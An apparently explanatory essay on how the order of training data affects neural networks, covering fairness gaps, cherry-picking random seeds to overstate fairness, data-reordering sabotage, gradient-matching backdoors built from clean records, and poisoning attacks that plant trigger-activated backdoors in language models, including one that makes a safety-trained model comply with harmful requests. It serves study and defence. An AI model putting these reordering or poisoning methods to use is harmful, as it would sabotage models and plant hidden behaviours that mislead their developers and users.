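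The remedy may be easy to reverse, because if one epoch is enough to remove a bias, one more epoch in another order may be enough to bring it back. A customer who fine-tunes the model on her own data, even in random order, could undo the correction without knowing it. FairBatch should be somewhat less vulnerable during training because it keeps checking for bias, but it also stops when training ends. The reweighing result suggests that a developer who combines two remedies should measure the gap again afterwards and record which group it favours.

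A non-random order doesn't prove bad faith, since even the most carefully balanced model may have one. But a developer can make the same edit to the same line of code either to balance the groups or to favour one, so an auditor needs to know what the final batches contained.

### Does a skewed start leave a lasting bias?

The lender imagined on Light Blue Touchpaper puts its ten rich men and ten poor women at the start of training. The evidence from Ganesh and colleagues suggests that the end matters more. Their models differed in almost everything up to the last few hundred batches and still ended with similar scores. Their adversary moves records of minority members to the start so that they count for less. Twenty records are also very few, less than a sixth of one batch in those experiments.

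This does not quite refute Anderson. All 50 runs used random orders in their early epochs, so none of the 1,000 saved models had started training with a skewed order. An experiment that varies the order only at the end of training would not detect any lasting effect of a skewed start.

Research on critical learning periods suggests that something like this can happen. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille (2017) gave networks defective images for part of their training and good ones afterwards. Some early defects permanently impaired the network, and how badly depended on when the defect began, how long it lasted and how large the network was. He suggests that in the first few epochs the network forms strong connections suited to the data it is receiving, and that these do not appear to change much later. Further training repaired the damage from other defects, such as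 turning the images upside down, which leaves their fine detail statistically the same.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods even in simple networks whose layers only multiply and add. Whether these periods appear depends on the number of layers and the structure of the data, and the paper attributes the learning of features to competition between sources of information. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that many training techniques bring little or no benefit after the critical period, so developers can stop using them at that point to save computing time.

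Competition between sources is the most promising route for Anderson's lender. In its opening batch sex predicts wealth perfectly, so the network might learn to rely on sex before it has learned anything better. How quickly would the rest of the data correct this? Take a linear model with two inputs, each either $+1$ or $-1$. One is sex and the other is some financial indicator. The correct score depends only on the financial indicator, but the skewed start has put all the weight on sex. If the two inputs disagree in a share $\varepsilon$ of the training records, each step of averaged gradient descent on a squared loss multiplies the mistaken weight by

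$$1 - 2\varepsilon\eta$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and unrelated inputs ($\varepsilon = 0.5$), the mistaken weight halves about every seven steps. If the inputs agree in 999 records out of 1,000, halving takes about 3,500 steps, because only one record in a thousand shows a difference between them. In that case, about 81% of the mistaken weight would remain after one epoch of 1,070 updates, and practically none after 321,000 updates.

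An early bias could survive if training is short and sex is nearly interchangeable with another input, or if a deep network turns out to have a critical period for this kind of mistake. Neither possibility lends much support to Anderson's example. The critical periods Achille describes last for epochs, whereas the twenty records take up a single step. A training set that represents the whole population also contains plenty of poor men and rich women to correct the early bias. But the experiments on critical periods measured how well a network learned its task, not the gap between groups. Nobody in the studies described here trained a network on a skewed mix first and compared the groups at the end. On current evidence, Anderson's lender would do much better to put its skewed records last and to use far more than twenty.

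### Keeping one shuffle out of many

Instead of arranging the data, a developer can train with many seeds and release the model she prefers. No one could detect this selection from the order alone.

Invented numbers show how much she gains. Suppose that the measured gap between groups follows a normal distribution across seeds, with a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 2. If $m_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the smallest of $n$ measured gaps is on average

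$$8 - 2\,m_n$$

For 50 seeds, $m_n$ is 2.25, so the smallest measured gap among the models is about 3.5 points. A developer who reports only the model with that gap appears to have more than halved the typical gap. A developer who wanted to discriminate could instead choose the model with the largest gap, about 12.5 points.

Part of the apparent gain is usually luck in the test. The gap measured on a finite test set is the model's true gap plus an error, and the search favours models whose errors happened to be flattering. If a share $r$ of the variance across seeds reflects real differences between the models and both parts are normal, the expected true gap of the chosen model is

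$$8 - 2\,r\,m_n$$

When half of the variance is test-set noise, that gives 5.75 points. This is regression to the mean, which is also why the student with the best mark in one exam will probably do slightly worse in the next.

| Seeds tried | Expected measured gap of the best model | Expected true gap if half the variance is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
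| 50 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

The chosen model is 2.25 points fairer than average, but the developer would be advertising twice that improvement. An auditor using test data that played no part in the choice should expect a result close to 5.75 rather than the advertised 3.5.

The share of noise varies a lot from case to case. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much reporting the best seed inflates ordinary predictive performance, scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Picking the best of 10 seeds raised the AUC by 0.016 on average, and picking the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The ratio of these gains is almost exactly $m_{100}/m_{10}$, so the normal model works well here. The study treats the whole gain as noise, because all the seeds were estimating the same underlying performance,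 and found that it almost disappeared in data sets with at least 5,000 records.

Even 5,000 records may be too few to measure a gap between groups reliably, because reliability depends on how many come from the smallest group. Amir and colleagues found only 49 Asian patients in one test set, so chance could strongly affect a gap measured there, however many other patients it contained. With the 39,000 people in the ACSIncome test set, seed selection would mostly pick up real differences between models. Selection would therefore work better as a remedy for unfairness, but it would also do more harm when a developer selects for bias.

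In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) show how misleading such a choice can be. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using a procedure meant to reduce the difference in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits into training and test data. Logistic regression was the worst on average, with a difference of 20.1 percentage points against 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. On one split, though, its difference was only 6.7 points, while the others ranged from 8.4 to 12.8. Anyone who reported that split alone could present the least fair model as the fairest. On a German credit data set, logistic regression again had the worst average, 9.2 points, but its difference was only 0.8 on its best split. The experiment varied the split, not the data order, but selecting a favourable shuffle works the same way.

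The name "d-hacking" comes from p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how developers can also report only the measures by which a model looks fair, and add or remove sensitive attributes in the analysis until the result is acceptable. Selecting both the seed and the measure can make a model look fairer than selecting only one. With 50 seeds and three unrelated measures that all behave like the one above, the best of the 150 results would average about 2.7 points. Real measures overlap, so the true average would lie between 2.7 and 3.5 points.

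*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) defines seed hacking in machine-learning research as choosing seeds that make a new method look better than its rival when it isn't. The paper gives a second reason against the practice: differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, requires a genuinely random seed.

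### How cheap the search can be

Here too, the epochs of a single run can replace many runs. Ganesh and colleagues looked for the fairest model among the last epochs of several runs. They varied the number of runs and epochs, and found that adding epochs worked as well as adding runs. The fairest model from the last fifty epochs of one run was about as fair as the fairest final model from fifty runs, with average odds of around 6% to 7% in both cases.

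A developer can therefore choose her result without changing the seed. She trains once, watches the gap between groups fluctuate from epoch to epoch, and stops when it is the size she wants. She could then truthfully tell an auditor that she had tried only one seed.

Seed selection can't produce a gap far larger than random shuffles normally give. In the hand-built adversarial order for the invented set of 900 people, the 50 women at the front are all high earners. Only 150 of the 450 women are high earners, so the chance that a random shuffle would fill those 50 places with high earners is about 2 in $10^{27}$, and no search over seeds will find such an order. A developer can get an ordinary bad draw by trying seeds until one produces it, but a very large gap requires arranging the records, which risks leaving evidence in the order.

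### When the law asks for a search

American discrimination law can give firms a reason to train many models and keep the fairest. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains how a disparate-impact case works. A rejected loan applicant, for example, first shows that the lender's decisions affect a protected group worse. The lender may reply that its model serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that meets the need equally well with a smaller disparity. Retraining often yields equally accurate models with different disparities, so scholars and some regulators have urged firms to look for such alternatives before anyone sues.

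How long must a firm keep looking? Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat this as a stopping problem: training should continue while the expected improvement from one more model is worth its cost. The expected improvement is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average margin if it does. They prove that with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the first factor never exceeds

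$$\bar p_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\alpha} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

after $t$ models, for any $t$ above 1 and whatever the distribution of gaps. The developer can therefore look at her results as she goes and stop when she likes without invalidating the guarantee. After 50 models and with $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is 13%. In the example above the best measured gap is 3.5 points, and no model can improve on it by more than 3.5, so one more run is worth at most 0.46 points on average. (The true value, for someone who knew the distribution, would be about a hundredth of a point. The bound is cautious because it assumes so little.) To extend the guarantee from measured gaps to true ones, Hays and colleagues need a further assumption, that regression to the mean does not weaken as the search goes on.

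Hays and colleagues tested the method on credit, employment and mortgage data. The highest and lowest disparities among the retrained models were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, the gain from training another had fallen to hundredths of a percent in every case, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. The models were logistic regressions and collections of decision trees, each trained on a different part of a sample of 3,000 records, so data order did not cause the differences between them. Hays and colleagues expect less variation with the much larger data sets that lenders use.

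The same search over random seeds can be a legal precaution or a deception, depending mainly on what the developer looks for and what she reports. If she tries 50 seeds, keeps the fairest model, tests it on fresh data and discloses the other 49, she has found a better model and described it accurately. If she reports only the winning score, she has exaggerated the model's fairness. If she keeps the least fair of the 50, any discarded model that is equally accurate and has a smaller gap could become evidence against her, because it is the sort of alternative a plaintiff has to produce. If she deliberately orders the records to disadvantage women, she may face a different claim, disparate treatment, which covers intentional discrimination. The plaintiff would then need evidence of what she did to the order and why.

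Courts can't settle such cases by comparing measured gaps alone. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd decision rule that approves exactly the people in the lender's development data who repaid, and everyone who applied after the model went into use. The rule has perfect accuracy on the development data and zero disparity among the later applicants, yet no lender could use it. They argue that a court should ask how a model is likely to perform on future applicants, which requires judging what is reasonable as well as measuring a score. A lucky seed is a much milder case of the same fault, because its score describes the test set better than the people who will apply next year.

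Courts have long expected plaintiffs to show that a disparity is more than random variation. Black and colleagues see a gap in the law, and argue that firms claiming their models are fair should likewise have to show that the result is more than luck. They recommend that developers document every analysis they run and register their fairness tests in advance. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, propose a related safeguard called multiverse analysis, in which the developer reports results for many defensible combinations of design choices instead of one. Either approach would reveal the forty-nine discarded shuffles, but only if the developer discloses having trained them.

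## How reordering clean data can damage a model or plant a backdoor

Unlike a developer who trains fifty models and keeps one, an intruder may control only the code that hands records to the network. Shumailov and colleagues studied how much harm such an intruder could do. Their attacker cannot change a record, a label or the network itself. In the blackbox setting, the attacker also can't see the network and knows nothing about the data before training starts. In the whitebox setting, the attacker can compute the network's loss on any record.

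Unlike the biased lender, the attacker may want to ruin the model, make training take longer, or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

### Ranking records with a surrogate model

To choose a harmful order, the attacker needs to know which records currently produce a high loss in the target network. A blackbox attacker estimates this with a surrogate model, a smaller network trained on the same batches as the target. During the first epoch, the attacker passes every batch on unchanged, stores a copy of each record and trains the surrogate. From the second epoch on, the attacker computes the surrogate's loss for every stored record, sorts the records by loss and replaces the data loader's batches with new ones. The surrogate continues to train, so the ranking changes from epoch to epoch.

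In principle, the attacker could work directly with the order-dependent term of the expansion for one epoch, but that would require gradients and second derivatives for every record. Shumailov and colleagues use the loss instead, which takes less computation, because large errors usually come with large gradients. The losses can come from a much weaker surrogate model. To attack ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, they used LeNet-5, a far smaller network that could not learn the task nearly as well. Attacks that change which records share a batch did about as much damage with LeNet-5's losses as with the target's own.

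The published attack needs at least two epochs because the attacker spends the first one observing the data. It therefore could not be used against a language model that sees each document only once. An attacker who already had a copy of the data could start immediately.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three attacks. Batch reordering changes the order of the batches but not their contents. Batch reshuffling regroups the records into new batches, still using each record once per epoch. Batch replacement repeats some records and leaves out others.

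For reordering and reshuffling they tried four sequences. With eight items whose losses are 1 to 8, the sequences look like this:

| Sequence | Losses in the order the network meets them |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| High to low | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 8, 1, 7, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4 |
| Oscillating outward | 5, 4, 6, 3, 7, 2, 8, 1 |

Batch reordering rearranges whole batches, while batch reshuffling rearranges individual records. Reshuffling lets the attacker make average losses differ much more between batches. Suppose the eight items are records and a random shuffle has paired them as (1, 6), (8, 3), (2, 7) and (5, 4). These batches have average losses of only 3.5 to 5.5, so sorting them achieves little. If the attacker sorts the records first and then divides the list into pairs, the averages range from 1.5 to 7.5.

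### How much accuracy each attack cost

Shumailov and colleagues attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on AGNews, which contains news texts sorted by topic. The table gives test accuracy with batches of 32, as a range over the four sequences. "Fixed" means the attacker reused the batches or records stored in the first epoch, and "redrawn" means the pipeline supplied a fresh random draw every epoch.

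| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Batch reordering, fixed | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Batch reordering, redrawn | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Batch reshuffling, fixed | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |
| Batch reshuffling, redrawn | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% | 49.7–88.5% |

Reshuffling ruined the CIFAR-10 model, and the table understates the damage because it reports the best epoch of each run. With fixed records, that was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only observing. In nearly all later epochs, the model's accuracy was about 10%, the level of random guessing.

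Reordering fixed batches lowered the image models' accuracy by 11 to 24 points. It made no visible difference to the text model on AGNews, though reshuffling could still bring that model's accuracy down to nearly half. Reshuffling with the inward oscillation lowered it by only one or two points.

Each figure comes from a single run. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 1 to 3 points for images and up to 15 for text. The collapse on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be noise, but the small differences on AGNews are not meaningful, and the ranking of the four sequences is unreliable on any task.

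The settings also suited the attacker, because order effects grow with the learning rate. The CIFAR-10 model trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD, at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default. Shumailov and colleagues also tried smaller rates, and report that the attacks work well as long as the rate is high enough and the surrogate learns without converging immediately.

### Which property of the shuffle protects

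Reordering the batches did much less damage when the pipeline redrew them in every epoch. Across all batch sizes and sequences, it lowered accuracy by more than three points in only one of 24 settings on the image tasks. Randomizing the contents of each batch therefore seems to protect a model much more than randomizing the sequence of batches, since an attacker who can only rearrange randomly drawn batches can do little harm.

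However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The pipeline for the two image tasks crops and rotates each photograph at random, and redrawing the batches also redrew those alterations. With fixed batches, the network saw the same altered images in every epoch, which makes them easier to memorise. It did memorise them, as training accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.5% without an attack to over 99% under reordering, while test accuracy fell. No reported run showed the same fixed images in a random order, so it isn't clear how much of the loss of about 12 points came from the order and how much from the missing variety. AGNews, which has no crops or rotations, lost no accuracy in either condition.

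The mathematics supports the conclusion all the same. Shumailov and colleagues analyse a simplified model with one weight, in which an attacker sorts the batches from the largest gradient to the smallest. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the batch gradients and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and let the second derivatives lie between $m$ and $M$. If the gradients are normally distributed, the attack is certain to increase the order-dependent term on average when

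$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m}-1\right)$$

Suppose that $M/m$ is 1.5, so that the right-hand side is 0.89, and that for single records $\sigma/\mu$ is 3. Averaging 32 random records divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{32}$, which leaves a ratio of 0.53, too small for the guarantee. Reshuffling puts similar records together, so hardly anything averages out and the ratio stays near 3. (An attack might still succeed below the threshold, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary.)

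People who search for helpful orders have also found that order matters less when each batch mixes classes. *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence of Sequential Gradient Methods* (2022) describes an algorithm that searches for a good order for the next epoch. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm reached about the same accuracy as random reshuffling when batches were mixed, but did significantly better than reshuffling when each batch held images of only one class. Mixing the classes divides the variance between batches by the batch size, which leaves little for a good order to improve or a malicious one to damage.

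That experiment left out batch normalization, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the current batch, because it might work poorly when a batch held a single class. Standard versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 include batch normalization. It may have added to the damage that reshuffling did to the image models, because batches of all easy or all hard images would distort those averages.

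It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Shumailov and colleagues also disrupted a model with no such component. They fitted a straight line to points scattered around $y = 2x + 17$, one point at a time, in order of error. The two parameters swung around the right values without settling, and raising the learning rate tenfold made the swings much wider. The line converged when they used batches of four. This is the same cycle as in the toy model with two groups, and averaging over a batch damps it in the same way.

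Theory also suggests a limit to what an attacker can do on well-behaved problems. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) gives a convergence bound for an adversary who picks the permutation in every epoch. Over a long enough run of $K$ epochs, the main term of the bound shrinks roughly as $1/K^2$. If the step size suits the length of the run, such an adversary can slow training but can't prevent it from converging. The same bound covers a pipeline that never shuffles. Deep networks do not satisfy the proof's assumptions, and on CIFAR-10 the reshuffled model showed no sign of recovering within 100 epochs.

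Developers can accidentally lose some of the protection that random order provides. Some code groups the records into batches first and then shuffles the batches, so the same records may stay together in the same batch in every epoch. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) searched public code on GitHub and found 290 files that batch before shuffling, compared with about 10,800 that shuffle first.

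Redrawing the batches also does not protect a model from an attacker who can then move examples between them. Even with freshly drawn batches, CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed at 35% or below under this reshuffling. CIFAR-100 models held up better with batches of 32, losing 13 to 19 percentage points, but with batches of 128 their accuracy fell to between 13% and 17%.

### One bad epoch

Because an intruder might have access for only a short time, Shumailov and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 only in its tenth epoch. They trained it on randomly ordered data before and after that epoch.

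The most damaging variant filled each batch with images of a single class. The network lost much of what it had learned, and its performance stayed lower for the rest of the run. Sorting whole batches from low loss to high, without changing their contents, did less damage, but accuracy was still about 3 points lower at epoch 100, after 90 epochs of ordinary random shuffling.

This is hard to reconcile with the evidence on group gaps, where a few hundred recent batches largely determined the score. Perhaps the tenth epoch falls in a critical learning period, so the network settled into a worse solution and stayed there. The two experiments also measured different things, and overall accuracy can stay a little lower permanently while the gap between groups changes sharply from epoch to epoch.

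The lasting loss of 3 points could also be due to chance. The standard deviation between runs on these image tasks was 1 to 3 points, so a loss of that size in one run is weak evidence at best. The paper's plots show how accuracy varied between batches, not between repeated runs. The collapse immediately after the class-by-class epoch is much better evidence, but a developer who watched test accuracy would see it and could go back to a saved copy of the model from epoch 9.

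### Imitating a poisoned batch with clean records

The attacks described so far only make a model worse. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to teach the network a specific behaviour, usually by adding poisoned records. For instance, the attacker puts a pattern on some training images and labels them all "aeroplane", so that the network learns to output "aeroplane" whenever the pattern appears. Someone inspecting the data can find those images.

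Shumailov and colleagues achieved an effect similar to data poisoning using only clean records. A batch affects a network only through the weight update it produces, which is based on the average of the records' gradients. Different batches can have nearly the same average. For example, a poisoned batch for a model with two weights might have the gradient $(0.6, -0.2)$. If one genuine record has the gradient $(1.0, 0.2)$ and another has $(0.2, -0.6)$, their average is exactly $(0.6, -0.2)$, so training on them moves the weights just as the poisoned batch would have.

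The attacker therefore prepares a poisoned batch $\hat X$, computes its gradient at the current weights $\theta_k$ and never shows it to the network. The next step is to look for genuine records $X$ in the training set that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\left\lVert \nabla L(\hat X, \theta_k) - \nabla L(X, \theta_k) \right\rVert^2$$

This technique is called gradient matching. Finding the best match would take far too long, so Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random candidates for each batch and kept the closest. Up to 30% of each batch consisted of ordinary records, which kept the model learning normally.

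How good can the best of 300 be? If a random candidate has a chance $q$ of being close enough, the number of draws needed to find one with probability $1-p$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln p}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.01$ this gives 299. So 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of the closest 1% of candidates, but in a network with millions of weights even those may be a poor match. Some targets cannot be matched however long the search runs. For example, if the second component of every genuine gradient were twice the first, no mixture of records could produce the gradient $(1, 1)$. The attack works because the match can be rough. An error in one batch matters little when the next batches push in a similar direction.

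They tested the method with VGG16, another image network, on CIFAR-10. One trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image, and the other was nine white lines that blanked out the top. The table shows how often the network gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present. The figures after the ± are standard deviations across the ten possible target classes.

| | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
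|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Poisoned images in the data | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Flag, with access to the model | 91.0 ± 13.0% | 77.1 ± 17.0% | 69.5 ± 20.7% |
| Flag, without access | 56.3 ± 19.6% | 48.8 ± 23.3% | 68.1 ± 18.6% |
| White lines, with access | 33.9 ± 7.4% | 25.0 ± 3.8% | 21.8 ± 4.5% |
| White lines, without access | 17.6 ± 3.7% | 16.6 ± 4.8% | 16.2 ± 4.0% |

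The paper's introduction reports 91% for attackers with access to the model and 68% for those without. These are the best results for each kind of attacker, and they come from different batch sizes. With batches of 32, attackers without access did 35 points worse than those with it, but with batches of 128 they did only about one point worse. Both differences are imprecise because the results vary across target classes.

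The white lines were a far weaker trigger than the flag. When the attacker had no access to the model, the lines raised the success rate from about 10% to 16 or 18%. Shumailov and colleagues think that the method mainly controls the network's output when it would make a mistake anyway, on inputs far from its training data, such as an image with a flag across it. Even without an attack, the network misclassified about 30% of images with a trigger. The 91% therefore does not show that clean records can teach a network arbitrary behaviour.

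Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed within a few points of normal, so the usual tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Most models learned the trigger after only three to five attack batches. The paper describes the full schedule inconsistently, as 80 attack batches at the end of training in one place and 10 in another.

The method also worked on text, but less reliably. With a trigger of 50 commas and batches of 32, Shumailov and colleagues got their chosen answer in 69% of cases with access to the model and 58% without it, compared with 16% when there was no attack. With batches of 128, the success rates fell to 5% and 3%.

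An attacker can also make a model misclassify one particular record, without using a trigger. After ten clean epochs, a few matched batches were usually enough to make the network give a chosen wrong answer for one randomly picked image. ResNet-18 needed three to five batches and VGG16 about 50, and no model lost more than 10% of its accuracy. The equivalent in a credit model would be using other people's genuine records to make it refuse one particular applicant, though nobody in the studies described here tried that.

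All of these results rely on batch replacement, in which the attacker draws matching records from the whole training set, so some appear too often and others are left out. The sequence is no longer a permutation of the data, and an auditor with a reliable order log could detect this by counting how often each record appears. An attacker might be able to get similar results with a true permutation by holding suitable records back until the end of an epoch. That would leave fewer candidates to choose from, and the experiments do not cover it.

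Gradient matching also requires the attacker to know the network's weights when choosing the records, or to have a surrogate that resembles the network closely enough. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) bases a defence on this requirement. If a certified random order is fixed only after the data have been chosen, nobody can tailor the records to the weights the network will have when it trains on them.

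### Later tests of order alone

In *Let the Neurons Die* (September 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues tried a more precise way to sabotage a network through data order. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit whose input is negative for every record passes no gradient back, stops learning and may never recover. Li and colleagues looked for a sequence of genuine records that would push as many units as possible towards this state.

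The attacker knows the network completely. Starting from the network's initial weights, the attacker tries each of 5,000 candidate records in first place and keeps the one that gives the weights of a chosen layer the smallest sum. The attacker then tries all the remaining candidates in second place, and so on. The chosen records go at the front of the training set, followed by the other records. The network trained for five epochs on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing.

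| Records placed at the front | Accuracy after one epoch | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96% | 95.45% | 95.93% |
| 20 | 93.02% | 94.77% | 95.39% |
| 50 | 92.73% | 94.20% | 95.67% |
| 75 | 91.95% | 93.77% | 95.27% |
| 100 | 92.06% | 93.82% | 95.04% |

The longest arrangement lowered test accuracy by 0.89 percentage points after five epochs, or 89 test images. Each row is one run with the same seed, so we can't tell how much of that drop an innocent change in the shuffle would have caused. Arranging more records didn't always do more lasting damage, since 20 records did more than 50. The attack also takes a lot of computation. Choosing 100 records as described requires about 25 million single-record updates, while the network processes only 300,000 records in its five epochs.

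This isn't a replication of the 2021 attacks, and the small effect doesn't refute them. Shumailov and colleagues arranged every batch in every epoch after the first, whereas Li and colleagues arranged a sixth of one per cent of the records once and left the rest of training alone. Their result bears more directly on Anderson's lender, who also relies on the first few records. An attacker with complete knowledge chose five times as many records as Anderson imagined, and the network was about 0.9 points worse both after the first epoch and after the fifth. In that single run the damage was small, but it had not faded. (The experiment measured overall accuracy, so it still leaves the question about groups open.)

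In March 2026, LeDoux reported a much larger effect in *The Order Is The Message*. The networks were trained on arithmetic modulo 9,973, where numbers wrap around to zero as the hours do on a clock. Every run used the same training set, which held 0.3% of the possible inputs. When the data was randomly reshuffled in every epoch, the network answered 0.30% of the test questions correctly after 5,000 epochs. With each of two orders that were repeated in every epoch, it reached 99.5%, after 487 epochs with one and 659 with the other. One of these two orders was random, drawn once and then reused. With an order designed to be harmful, the network did not learn at all.

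LeDoux explains this by how order effects accumulate. Their total grows in proportion to the number of steps if every step's effect points in the same direction, but only with the square root of that number if the directions are random, which makes it a hundred times smaller after 10,000 steps. On this account, random reshuffling makes the order effects mostly cancel but doesn't remove them. LeDoux measured the order-dependent part of the gradient at about 85% of the total size in every condition, including the random one.

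One independent researcher ran the experiment on one artificial task, modular arithmetic, which has a regular solution that a regular data order can happen to match. Tasks involving photographs or loan records have no such regular solution. Still, the experiment shows that changing only the order of the data, while using every record equally often, can determine whether a network learns anything. It also gives a reason to reshuffle the data every epoch rather than repeat a single shuffle, because repetition lets the same order effect build up.

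### Why not simply change the data?

The statistician Andrew Gelman found the 2021 paper interesting but was unimpressed by its restriction to attackers who change only the order of the data. He wrote in *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* that anyone who can change the order "should be able to change the data too, no?"

Some of his readers disagreed. One pointed out that a single line setting the random seed would look harmless if it were included in a large batch of code changes and described as an aid to reproducibility. Anyone with the original data can also detect altered records by comparing the two, whereas few people would think to check the order. Another reader doubted that a bad order would stay hidden, because accuracy would vary strangely from batch to batch.

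An attacker can't reproduce the loss-based attacks by choosing a seed in advance, because those attacks sort the records again in every epoch according to the current losses. A 32-bit seed gives about 4.3 billion possible orders, and the chance that any of them comes close to sorting 50,000 images by loss is practically zero. With one line of code, an attacker could choose an ordinary shuffle that happens to produce a worse model, but anything stronger needs code that keeps running in the pipeline throughout training.

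Gelman's objection is strongest as a point about effort, because an attacker can do much more damage by changing the data. In the MNIST study, Li and colleagues also let the attacker add 200 artificial images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 genuine ones. The developer then shuffled everything and trained a network with fresh initial weights. In most cases, accuracy after five epochs was 86 to 88% instead of 96%. This was about ten times the damage done by the most damaging arrangement of clean records, even though the attacker had no control over the order. The damage varied with the digit, and some networks recovered within the five epochs.

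### How order affects poisoned data

Shuffling scatters bad records among good ones, but the largest experiments on poisoned language models suggest that this doesn't weaken the attack and may even help the attacker.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They placed poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

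To test whether the position of poisoned examples mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, on data that taught it to comply whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They put the poisoned examples at the beginning or end of the data, or spread them evenly throughout, and repeated each experiment five times.

| Position of the poisoned examples | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling steadily |
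|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most effective | Most effective |
| All at the end | Similarly effective with about 100 or more | Ineffective |
| All at the beginning | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

An attacker who could choose where to put the poisoned examples would therefore do no better than a random shuffle. The effect of poison placed early tends to fade, and long enough training on clean examples reduced the attack's success to almost zero. Poison placed at the end has little effect if the learning rate has already dropped. This fits the suspicion that a falling learning rate also weakens the effect of skewed final batches, though none of these studies measured a gap between groups under a falling learning rate.

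As an exception to this pattern, twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that fine-tuning on clean examples first makes the behaviour harder to learn. Consistent with this, the attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples when fewer clean examples came before it.

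The way poisoned examples are grouped into batches also affects a backdoor attack. In further experiments with Pythia, an openly published language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples within a batch. When that share was higher, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, so packing the examples into fewer batches makes each one less effective. When there are only a few poisoned documents, a shuffle puts nearly every one in a different batch, and so in a separate training step.

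## Finding where a training pipeline is not random

Shuffling can fail without an attack. In a typical pipeline, a reader opens the data files, which are usually split into shards if the data set is large. A shuffle buffer or a sampler decides which record comes next, worker processes assemble the batches, and one or more processors train the model on them. A mistake at any of these stages can leave the data partly or wholly in its stored order, and training normally continues without an error message.

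### Reading the files

The simplest fault is that nobody turned on shuffling. In PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for training neural networks, a component called DataLoader supplies the batches, and its shuffle setting is off by default. The setting works only for data sets whose records DataLoader can fetch by number, according to the official documentation, *torch.utils.data* (2025). When records arrive as a stream, for example from a remote server, the developer's code entirely controls their order.

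TensorFlow, another framework, comes with a library of ready-made data sets, TFDS. Its copy of the photograph collection ImageNet has 1,281,167 training examples in 1,024 shards. As TensorFlow's *TFDS and determinism* explains, the library by default reads 16 shards in rotation, 16 examples at a time, and follows the same order in every epoch. Any randomness then has to come from a shuffle buffer later in the pipeline. A developer can tell the library to reshuffle the shards for each epoch, but if she also fixes the seed to make her results reproducible, the shard order repeats every epoch unless she changes the seed each time.

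Shuffling the shards also leaves the records inside them close to their stored order. In the guide's example with shuffled shards, the first 20 records come from two short stretches of ImageNet, records 329,050 to 329,056 and 568,017 to 568,031. If someone wrote the files group by group, the records in each stretch would come from a single group.

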